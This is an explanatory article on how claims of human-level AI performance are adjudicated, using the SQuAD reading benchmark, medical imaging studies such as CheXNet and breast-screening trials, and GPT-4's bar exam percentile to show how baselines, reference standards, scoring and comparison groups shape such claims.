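# How claims that AI has reached human or expert level are judged afterward

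## What a claim of human-level performance says

A human-level claim is a statement that an AI system performs a named task as well as, or better than, a named group of people. Companies and laboratories have made such claims about chess, quiz shows, reading, medical scans, professional exams and mathematics. Adjudication is the process by which other people later uphold, narrow or reject the claim. Usually no official body is in charge. Outside researchers rerun the test, journalists investigate, the test's makers comment, and a consensus may form over months or years.

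### A reading test in January 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD, contains more than 100,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, presented it as a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a fixed scoring method for comparing systems. Every answer is a stretch of text from a paragraph shown with the question. Most of the questions are for training systems. For an official result, a team submits its program to Stanford, which runs it on 9,533 hidden questions.

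On January 3, 2018, Microsoft submitted a program that gave the exact expected words for 82.650% of the test questions. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, followed on January 5 with 82.440%. The human score on the Stanford leaderboard was 82.304%. Microsoft's lead over the human score was about 33 questions, and Alibaba's was about 13.

Microsoft spoke of human parity, though Ming Zhou of Microsoft Research Asia added that people were still much better overall at the complexity and nuance of language. Alibaba was less guarded. Its chief scientist for language processing hailed "the milestone where machines surpass humans in reading comprehension" in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, an article on Alizila, the company's own news site. *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018), a Bloomberg story in Fortune, reported that the program answered more than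 100,000 questions, but that is the size of the whole dataset, not the test.

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to write the questions and mark the answers in the text. They then paid other crowdworkers to answer the test questions again, so that each had at least three answers. To get a human score, they treated the second answer to each question as the human's and checked it against the others. The recommended pace was five questions in two minutes, and the pay was $9 an hour. The human answers lost points mostly because workers disagreed about which words to include. For example, one would mark "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

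The test's makers played down the result. One of them told the Verge, a technology site, that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder", and Full Fact's *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) quoted the remark in its verdict on the press reports. In June, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang accepted in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that systems had passed the human exact-match score, but called them "still far from true language understanding". They also wrote that the 2016 method had probably underestimated people, since it scored a single person's answers. Yet human-level performance had been the test makers' own target. As recently as April 2017, Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang had named it as the challenge still open in *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (2017).

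### The parts of a claim

To check a claim like Alibaba's, a reader needs to know the system, the task, the reference standard, the comparison group, the test conditions, the score and the grader.

Both *systems* that beat the human score, which represented a single crowdworker, were ensembles, programs that combine the outputs of several trained models. Microsoft's single model scored 79.901% and Alibaba's 80.436%, both below the human score. The *task* was to copy the answer from a paragraph that was sure to contain it, which Full Fact likened to a single cut and paste.

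The *reference standard* is the source of the answers that count as correct, which here was what other crowdworkers had marked. Full Fact describes a question about the home of the Scottish Parliament. One person answered "Edinburgh" and two answered "Scottish Parliament building", and the human score fell although nobody had misread anything.

The *comparison group* is the people whose performance the AI has to match. In this case, they were workers in the United States or Canada with a good record on earlier tasks. The *test conditions* are the time, tools, information, number of attempts and answer format each side gets. The workers had 24 seconds and no feedback on what style of answer the test rewarded, while the programs had more than 87,000 worked examples to learn that style from.

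The choice of *score* mattered most, because SQuAD has two. Exact match gives credit only for the expected words, while F1 gives partial credit for overlap. F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. For example, if the answer is "monsoon trough" and the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough", P is 1 and R is 2/4, because the scoring ignores "the". F1 is then 0.67, while exact match is zero. On F1, the crowdworkers were still more than two and a half points ahead, with 91.221 to Alibaba's 88.607 and Microsoft's 88.493.

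Stanford ran the *grader*, a script that compares strings of text, so nobody disputed the count. Grading is harder when markers have to judge a written argument, as at a mathematics olympiad.

The sentence "AI beats humans" names the system and the comparison group in one word each and omits the other five parts. Alibaba's own text was more complete than the headlines. It gave the test, the figures and the exact-match metric, but left out F1 and the crowdworkers. Such details can also become distorted when a claim is repeated. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, described the human readers as answering multiple-choice questions, although SQuAD's questions are not multiple choice.

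How much hangs on the comparison group becomes clear from the other attempts to give people a score on SQuAD. The makers of a rival reading test, in *NewsQA* (2016), used a different method and got a human F1 of 80.7. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, sat the test themselves. The graduate students and postdocs among them first worked through 500 practice questions and compared their answers with the official ones, then answered about 1,000 more. They scored 95.1. A human baseline is the score on record for the comparison group, and SQuAD had at least three:

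| Human baseline (F1) | How researchers got it | First leaderboard entry to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7 | *NewsQA* team's own method | January 2017 (IBM, 81.3) |
| 91.2 | One crowdworker's answer per question | September 2018 (Microsoft, 91.7) |
| 95.1 | Practiced graduate students and postdocs | May 2019 (Google and Carnegie Mellon, 95.1, a tie) |

The dates are approximate because the researchers did not all use the same questions. Even so, the possible dates for machines matching people on SQuAD span more than two years, and January 2018 is among them only when answers are scored by exact match.

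### Four meanings of "human-level"

"Human-level" can refer to the level of the average adult, the median practitioner (the one in the middle when practitioners are ranked by skill), the best individual, or a team of experts. Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI names the right species in 78 of 100 recordings of birdsong. Whether that score is human-level depends on which of these it is compared with.

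| Comparison group | Correct out of 100 | Is an AI with 78 "human-level"? |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 12 | Yes |
| Median professional ornithologist | 71 | Yes |
| Best ornithologist tested | 93 | No |
| Five ornithologists who confer | 96 | No |

A press officer could write "AI outperforms humans" and a critic "AI still well short of human experts", and both would be right.

People use "human-level performance" for different standards, as definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as able as people across most intellectual work) show. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult", which is somewhat above the average adult. The Levels of AGI scheme, tabulated in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), uses percentiles of "skilled adults": the 50th, or median, for "competent",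 the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso". In that table, spelling and grammar checkers count as expert-level narrow AI, which few readers would expect.

A score at the 90th percentile beats 90% of the scores in a group, but it means little unless one knows who is in the group. With the same 78 answers, the birdsong program might be at the 99th percentile of all adults and the 60th percentile of ornithologists. The later argument over AI and the bar exam centered on who was in the comparison group.

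The famous matches tested AI against the best individual players. IBM's Deep Blue played Garry Kasparov at chess, and its Watson system played Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts those matches with tests of language understanding, where researchers often estimate the human baseline "naively or vaguely". Pooling several people's answers brings the baseline closer to the performance of a group than of an individual. For the second version of SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected an average of 4.8 crowdworker answers per question and used the majority answer. The human exact-match score was 86.9%, compared with 82.3% before, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions had also changed.

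The right human baseline depends on how the result will be used. A museum that wants software to label its archive of bird sounds should compare the software with the median ornithologist rather than the average adult, because it would otherwise hire an ornithologist.

### What a score can hide

SQuAD 2.0, released in June 2018, added more than 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, though it contains something that looks like an answer. A program should decline to answer these questions. It can now make two new kinds of error, answering a question that has no answer or declining one that does, and a single average score does not separate them. If unanswerable questions are the condition to detect, sensitivity is the share of them that the program declines, and specificity is the share of answerable questions that it does not decline. A program that declines every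 question has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, which makes it useless. It still scores 48.9 on SQuAD 2.0, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions have no answer. The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3, which is closer to that score than to the human score of 89.5.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in the data an AI was trained on. SQuAD's test set is kept hidden to prevent this, but a second set of questions, for use during development, is public along with its answers. Miller and colleagues identified three leaderboard entries, with scores that didn't fit the pattern of the rest, whose builders had trained directly on that public set. To check the other systems, more than 100 of them, Miller's group wrote a new test from fresh Wikipedia articles using the original method. The systems kept nearly the same scores and ranking,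 so years of competition on one test had not made the results unreliable. The best system fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while the human readers fell from 95.1 to 92.4.

Outsiders can rarely run such a clean check on a large language model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), which disputes the headline in its title, pointed out that OpenAI had released no information about the training data of its most advanced models.

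Even an honest score may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a written intelligence test that works well on humans. A dog would score zero, partly because dogs cannot read, so the test would be a poor measure of the dog's intelligence. A test designed for one kind of mind may fail on another, and with AI it can overstate ability. Mitchell recalls a system that classified skin cancers well from photographs but used the presence of a ruler in the picture as an important cue.

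For SQuAD, there was evidence of this before the announcements. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), Jia and Liang used a program to add one distracting sentence to each paragraph, designed not to change the right answer or mislead people. The average F1 of sixteen published systems dropped from 75 to 36. But a year later, Liang and co-authors noted that systems trained on similar examples are not easily fooled by such sentences.

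Miller and colleagues' tests on new kinds of text are harder to dismiss, because nobody designed those texts to confuse a machine. They applied SQuAD's method to *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Systems lost an average of 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 F1 points respectively, while human readers lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The system that had tied with the human readers on Wikipedia scored 81.7 on the Amazon reviews, compared with their 92.1. The claim that it could answer questions on Wikipedia paragraphs as well as a practiced graduate student held up under a careful check, but the broader claim that machines read as well as people did not, at least for the systems of 2020.

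### How a verdict forms

Most verdicts start with an announcement, which the press shortens. Outsiders then re-examine the test, and the claimant or the test's makers reply. People may eventually agree, the dispute may continue, or a newer system may pass the old mark by so much that nobody cares anymore who was right.

Full Fact published the first outside check of the SQuAD claim on January 30, two weeks after the claim was made. It ruled that computers were not getting better than humans at reading, and that the result was an academic milestone, not a practical one. It quoted Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University, who said that the human evaluation assessed the quality of the dataset, not people's abilities. His account is generous to the test's makers, because Rajpurkar and colleagues had put the human score in their 2016 abstract as the measure of how far machines had to go.

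Stanford responded with a harder test, SQuAD 2.0, on which people led the best system by 23 points. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, systems passed the human F1 score on the original SQuAD in September 2018, which answered the objection that people still led on this more forgiving measure, and passed the human F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019, nine months after its release. By 2023 the best systems led people by 4.1 points of exact match on SQuAD 2.0 and by 8.3 points on the original test, where Alibaba's margin had been only 13 questions.

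The dispute over baselines continued with SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks on which systems had also overtaken people. Declerck and colleagues found that on almost all of the tasks, systems and people had not answered the same set of questions. Systems were tested on the full set, but for six of the tasks the human score was based on a sample of 100 questions, in one case 3% of the set.

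## How the correct answer is set: medical imaging

A medical scan is harder to check than an answer in SQuAD, which anyone could compare with the paragraph it came from. Whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is pneumonia depends on what is happening in the patient's lung, so researchers usually ask doctors to decide. These doctors are often colleagues of the doctors the AI is compared with. If the doctors who set the answer get a case wrong, the test counts a correct reading of it as a mistake.

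### Five ways to label a scan

The easiest label to obtain comes from the written report that a radiologist, a doctor who specializes in interpreting scans, filed when the patient was treated. A program searches the report for words such as "pneumonia" and ignores phrases such as "no sign of pneumonia". This makes it practical to label 100,000 images, but reports are incomplete. The Australian radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2022) points out in the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* that some reports state only that nothing has changed since the last scan. Radiologists also leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about.

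A *single reader* can look at each image afresh, but the labels will include that person's oversights and habits. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* notes that most work on chest X-rays has relied on reports or individual readers, and both can introduce errors.

With a *majority vote*, several doctors label the image separately and the most common answer counts as correct. This filters out a mistake by one doctor, but it also discards a correct finding when only one of three doctors notices a faint sign.

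In a *panel that discusses disagreements*, a doctor who saw a sign the others missed can point it out. However, discussion takes a lot of expensive time, a confident member may talk the others into a mistake, and the result is still an opinion about an image.

*Biopsy and follow-up* provide evidence from outside the image. In a biopsy, a pathologist examines a sample of tissue. But doctors only take tissue from patients they suspect have the disease, usually because a radiologist flagged the scan. If the radiologist missed a tumor and the AI found it, there may be no biopsy, and the AI's correct answer is counted as a false alarm. Researchers therefore also wait a year or more to see who develops the disease.

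Waiting creates a different error, because the tumor may not have been visible on the original scan. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) studied 119 interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) found nothing abnormal in 82 cases, even though they knew cancer had followed. If a test counts all 119 as misses, it includes 82 cancers that readers probably could not have seen.

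### How a model can outscore a perfect reader

Suppose a panel labels 100 scans as diseased or healthy and gets 90 right. A perfect reader disagrees with the panel on the other ten, so it scores 90 against the panel's labels. Now suppose a model has learned from thousands of scans labeled by similar panels. It agrees with the panel on 86 of the 90 scans the panel got right and repeats eight of the panel's ten mistakes.

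| Reader | Agrees where the panel is right | Agrees where the panel is wrong | Test score | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Model | 86 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 94 | 88 |

The model appears to beat the perfect reader by four points, although it is wrong about 12 patients and the perfect reader is wrong about none. In general, if the panel is right in a share *p* of yes-or-no cases, and a reader repeats a share *c* of the panel's mistakes, the reader's score minus their true accuracy equals (1 − *p*)(2*c* − 1). The score is therefore too high whenever a reader repeats more than half of the panel's mistakes. The model's score is too high by 0.1 × 0.6, or six points, and the perfect reader's is ten points too low.

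Doctors in a comparison group may also share some of a panel's mistakes, since they had similar training. But a model whose training labels came from the same process as the test labels has had far more opportunity to learn those mistakes. Oakden-Rayner calls this a silent failure because the test results look good and don't reveal the problem. Random mistakes distort the comparison less, since neither doctors nor models can learn to predict them and they lower the scores of both.

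### Pneumonia on chest X-rays

In November 2017, a year after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, a Stanford group led by Andrew Ng released a model that reads chest X-rays. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) reported that the model detected pneumonia "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". Ng went further on Twitter. According to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care, he wrote that "we can now diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays better than radiologists" and asked whether radiologists should worry about their jobs. The university's news story, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (Kubota, 2017), also described the model as diagnosing pneumonia.

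CheXNet learned from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays whose labels a program had extracted from written reports. Four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience labeled 420 other images from the collection for the test. The radiologists were both the comparison group and the reference standard. In the first version of the paper, Rajpurkar and colleagues scored each radiologist against the majority vote of the other three, and scored CheXNet against each group of three.

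The final version instead used F1, as SQuAD had, with one reader's labels as the reference for another's. The team counted CheXNet as a fifth reader, calculated F1 for every pair, and averaged each reader's scores. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although one of the four scored 0.442.

Counting agreement with CheXNet toward the radiologists' scores helped them, although it looks unfair. F1 between two readers is the same whichever one is treated as correct, so the four comparisons between CheXNet and the radiologists, which average 0.435, count toward both CheXNet's score and the radiologists' average. Without them, the radiologists' average falls to about 0.37, because the radiologists agreed with CheXNet more than they agreed with one another.

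This makes CheXNet a good predictor of what a Stanford radiologist would call pneumonia, but the test included no laboratory results or follow-up to show whether it was right about the patients more often than the radiologists. The radiologists worked without the patient's history, earlier scans or a side view, all of which they might have in a hospital. Rajpurkar and colleagues listed these limits and cited research in which up to 15% of accurate diagnoses needed the side view.

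The best-known criticism concerned the labels. Oakden-Rayner looked at 50 images for each label in ChestX-ray14 and accepted a label if the image could plausibly show the condition. Only 60% of the pneumonia labels passed, and 50% passed under a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. For emphysema, a disease that destroys the lung's air sacs, 14% passed. Most of the other images showed air trapped under the skin, called subcutaneous emphysema, which the program had not distinguished from the lung disease. Of the images correctly labeled as pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, 80% showed a chest drain because treatment had already started, so a model could do well on that label by learning to recognize drains.

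Rajpurkar replied in Practical Patient Care that most of these concerns did not apply, because radiologists had labeled the test images by eye. He was largely right about the pneumonia comparison. The worked example above applies only to a model that has learned the same mistakes that are in the test labels, and CheXNet was trained on a different and worse set of labels. When Stanford's researchers scored those original report-based labels against their radiologists, the F1 was only 0.288, so the model had done better than the labels it learned from.

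His answer does not cover the paper's other claim, that CheXNet beat all earlier models on all 14 conditions in the collection. That test did use the report-based labels. The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. CheXNet's highest AUC was 0.937, for emphysema, whose labels were the least accurate in Oakden-Rayner's review.

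In 2018, the Stanford group tested a successor model on 420 X-rays for which specialist radiologists had set the answers. On emphysema, the model's AUC was 0.704, against 0.911 for the radiologists. On pneumonia, the difference was not statistically significant. The claim to outperform radiologists on pneumonia therefore shrank to a claim to match them on single images, without other information about the patient, and the claim about diagnosis was never tested.

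### Diabetic eye disease

Google researchers measured how much the choice of reference standard can change a result. In 2016, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues described in the medical journal *JAMA* a Google system that detected diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness. The study used the majority vote of a group of ophthalmologists as the correct answer. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues then examined the effect of having specialists discuss the images with each other.

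Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. They agreed on 210 cases of moderate or worse disease. Working alone, the three had caught 74.4%, 74.6% and 82.1% of these cases. Their majority vote had caught 185, or 88.1%. In the other 25, at least two of the three had initially seen mild disease or none. By majority vote, they had also flagged ten photographs that they cleared after discussion.

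Scored against the majority vote, a reader who matched the final consensus on every photograph would therefore have had 35 errors and a sensitivity of 94.9% rather than 100%. Many of the disagreements had ordinary causes. Dust on the camera lens can look like a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and real microaneurysms are easy to miss. The specialists said afterward that they had been more precise than they usually are in the clinic.

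Grading against the vote had slightly overstated the performance of Google's original model, which had an AUC of 0.952 against the vote and 0.942 against the consensus. The gap is much smaller than in the invented example. Krause and colleagues also improved the model by using consensus grades for a further 3,737 photographs to choose its settings, and by giving it sharper images and more training data. Its AUC rose to 0.986 on both standards.

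The researchers concluded that the new model was about as good as an individual ophthalmologist or retina specialist. On the five-step scale, its agreement with the consensus was 0.84 on a measure that corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more heavily. The ophthalmologists scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and the best retina specialist scored 0.91. The comparison with the ophthalmologists is fairer because they had no part in setting the consensus, which the retina specialists had negotiated themselves.

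In judging whether the disease was at least moderate, the decision that matters most to a screening clinic, the model missed 6 of the 210 cases, while the most sensitive ophthalmologist missed about 50. But it raised 123 false alarms, compared with about 14 to 40 for each ophthalmologist. Google had set it to be sensitive because a doctor can check the patients it flags. The claim of parity holds up well here, though the consensus was itself a judgment from photographs, and other examinations, such as a scan of the retina's layers, might have changed some of the answers.

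### Breast screening and the argument over transparency

For breast cancer, researchers can use biopsy and follow-up to set the correct answer. Scott Mayer McKinney and colleagues at Google and its partners did so in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening*, published in *Nature* in January 2020. They ran their system on old mammograms from Britain and the United States and compared its answers with the decisions radiologists made at the time. A woman counted as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months in the British data or 27 months in the American data.

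The AI's false positive rate was lower than the radiologists' by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 points in the British data. Its false negative rate was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points. The difference between the countries partly reflects who the AI was compared with. One radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, while two do in Britain, and the British gains were over the first reader. Compared with the two readers' joint decision, the AI was only "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. In a separate test on American mammograms, the AI also outscored each of six radiologists.

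This was stronger evidence than CheXNet's because a model could not score better by copying a panel's opinions. However, radiologists had decided which women had a biopsy, which gave the radiologists an advantage. The mammograms were also all old, so nobody knew how doctors would behave when using the AI.

The main public objection, made by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, was that outsiders could not check the result. Google had not released the code, saying it depended too heavily on internal tools, and the two datasets were under license. The written description also had gaps. For two of the system's three neural networks, it omitted the learning rate, which controls how quickly a network changes during training. Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked for the code, the trained model, or at least the model's predictions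 alongside the correct labels, so that others could redo the statistics. Without these, they wrote, the Google paper was a "promotion of a closed technology".

McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, agreed that transparency mattered but gave three reasons for caution. Widely releasing medical images changes the balance of risks for patients. Nobody had settled who would be liable if a freely available system harmed someone. And an attacker might be able to extract information about the training data from the model. Levi Waldron, one of the critics, told the trade site DOTmed that such an attack could reveal only a mammogram and whether radiologists had found cancer in it, which he thought could hardly harm anyone.

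The reply's privacy arguments are reasonable for the images, but they do not explain why Google could not publish a table of anonymous predictions and outcomes, or let a few independent researchers test the system under supervision, which the critics had also suggested. Readers therefore had to trust Google's report of the result, though none of this showed that the result was wrong.

### Two reviews of the whole field

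Liu, Faes and colleagues (2019) reviewed 82 studies in *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging*. Only 25 had tested the AI on data from a new source, and only 14 of those had also given the same cases to health professionals, which was necessary for a direct comparison on unfamiliar data. In those 14 studies, average sensitivity was 87.0% for the AI and 86.4% for the professionals, and average specificity was 92.5% for the AI and 90.5% for the professionals.

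Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 non-randomized studies and found only two published randomized trials. In 61 of the 81 studies, the abstract stated that the AI was at least as good as the clinicians. Only nine studies had collected new data rather than using archives, and only six had tested the AI in a real clinic. The reviewers rated 58 as having a high risk of bias. The median comparison group contained four experts, the same number as CheXNet's. The code was unavailable for 93% of the studies, so Google was typical in keeping its code secret.

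The reviews are consistent with each other. The better studies tended to find that AI and doctors were about equally accurate, but most of the announcements rested on designs too weak to establish it. Doubting the evidence was therefore reasonable in 2020, even though AI did match doctors on some tasks.

### What randomized trials added

The record of earlier detection software for mammograms was a good reason to insist on trials. American clinics adopted this software in the 1990s and 2000s after it had done well in preliminary studies, but Oakden-Rayner notes that patients did not benefit and that it may even have harmed some of them. A doctor can ignore a correct alert or waste time on false ones, and a test on archived scans will not show either.

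The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in a public screening program to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. The commercial software Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could see the software's findings while they worked.

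The results came out in stages:

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, first analysis | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. At that stage the trial could only show that AI support had not made detection worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that in the later analysis detection was 29% higher and the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower.

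Finding more cancers is not automatically a benefit, because some tumors grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better check is the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. This rate should fall if the AI group's extra cancers would soon have caused symptoms. It was 12% lower in the AI group, but a difference of that size could be due to chance. The trial only required the AI group to do no worse, and it met that requirement. Sensitivity was significantly higher in the AI group, but it would also rise if the extra cancers were harmless. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* panel thought harmless cancers were unlikely to be the main explanation, since most of the extra tumors were invasive but still small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

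MASAI confirmed that AI could take over much of the second reader's work without loss of accuracy, which McKinney's team had only simulated. It used another company's software, so it does not settle whether Google's system was as good as reported. It also did not test AI without a doctor, because a radiologist read every mammogram.

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, addressed that question more directly. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the three together did better than the usual two. In 2023, Dembrower and colleagues, who ran the study, also calculated that the AI's flags alone would have caught 246 cancers and the two radiologists' flags together 250, a difference within the study's margin for non-inferiority. Radiologists still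 discussed the flagged cases before deciding which women to call back. The claim that AI can match radiologists at picking out suspicious screening mammograms has therefore held up in better tests than those it was first based on.

A trial's result may not carry over exactly to later versions of the software. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a comparison on older mammograms, found that version 2.1 gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%), so the update mostly improved the software's performance on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

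Each of these systems does one job. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT, which accept any image and any question, at first did worse against radiologists. In *Radiology's Last Exam* (2025), Datta and colleagues tested several of them on 50 difficult scans from different parts of the body. Board-certified radiologists named the right condition in 83% of cases and trainees in 45%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the same cases, above the trainees. Both companies have since released much stronger models.

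## Which people the machine is compared with: the bar exam and other baselines

Thousands of people take the American bar exam every year, so an AI that takes it can be compared with far more people than the four experts typical of the imaging studies. But the people who take it in one month differ from those who take it in another. When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, it wrote that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, compared the same score with different groups of test takers and got ranks from about the 90th percentile down to the 45th.

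### How 297 points became the 90th percentile

Many US states license lawyers with the Uniform Bar Exam, which is scored out of 400 points. Half of the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions. Six essays are worth another 120 points, and two practical tasks, such as drafting a memo from a file of documents, are worth 80. The passing score ranges from 260 to 273 and is most often 270.

In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave the model official questions and credited it with 297 points, made up of 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. OpenAI reported 298, the figure Martínez uses. Katz's group wrote mainly about passing. Their March 2023 draft mentioned the percentile only in a footnote, which said that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". OpenAI put the percentile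 on its product page. Its technical report gave sources for the percentiles on other exams but not for the one on the bar exam.

The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles, and the states normally report only pass rates. People therefore usually estimate percentiles from charts that Illinois published for its own, similar exam before it adopted the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart but at the 70th on the July 2018 chart, where GPT-4's score is at about the 68th.

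Many people who fail the bar exam in July try again in February. In Illinois in 2025, repeaters made up 535 of the 754 people who took the exam in February, but only 407 of the 2,268 in July, according to The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026). First-timers also did worse in February, when 53% passed, compared with 84% in July. On the older charts that Martínez used, the median February candidate scored about 264 and the median July candidate about 282. OpenAI's statement was therefore roughly true of the people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019, but few readers would have guessed that it described this group.

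### One score in four populations

The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of it nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates, and then with those who passed, the closest of these groups to practicing lawyers. Nobody publishes the score distribution for either group, so he estimated both.

He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to have about the same average, which gives a mean of 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked out the standard deviation, σ, from New York's results. A standard table converts the share of first-timers who fall below the passing score *x* into *z*, the number of standard deviations between *x* and the mean μ, and σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*. His percentiles imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is 10.4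 points above the mean, or 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

The step from there to people who passed is simple arithmetic. About 31% of first-timers score below 270. Of every 100 first-timers, GPT-4 beat 62, but 31 of those failed the exam. It therefore beat 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. (Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, which is his result for a score of 300.)

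| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Written half (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, February 2019 | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Illinois, July 2018 | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates (estimate) | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed (estimate) | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last figure in the table is the least certain, because Martínez excluded everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, and some of those people pass by doing well on multiple choice. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's rank a little, but the overall pattern would hold, because GPT-4 ranked much lower on writing than on multiple choice in every group. There were earlier signs of this weakness in OpenAI's own figures, which placed GPT-4 at about the 54th percentile on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, and no higher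 than the 44th on a high-school exam in English language and composition.

### Who graded the essays

All of these ranks are based on the reported score, which Martínez also checked. He reran the multiple-choice questions 50 times, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, against 75.7% in the original study. The wording of the prompt changed the score more than random variation between runs did. GPT-4 got 70.9% when he asked it only to answer the question, without mentioning the bar exam, and 79.5% when he included sample questions and answers. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

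The written half was harder to check because people had to judge it. Two of the original researchers, a law professor and a practicing attorney, read GPT-4's answers and agreed on a grade for each. Martínez pointed out that official graders train for the job, follow a detailed scoring guide for each question, and first grade the same 30 essays, without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz's team instead compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" from real candidates, which Maryland publishes without disclosing their scores.

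The conversion of GPT-4's written scores into points raises another doubt. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, on both the essays and the practical tasks. It was credited with 84 of 120 points for the essays and 56 of 80 for the tasks, exactly 70% of each. Examiners scale real candidates' written scores to the multiple-choice results, so each candidate's points depend on how others did. Under that method, GPT-4's total of 140 written points could have been higher or lower. Martínez calculated that nine fewer points would have dropped its written rank among first-timers from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

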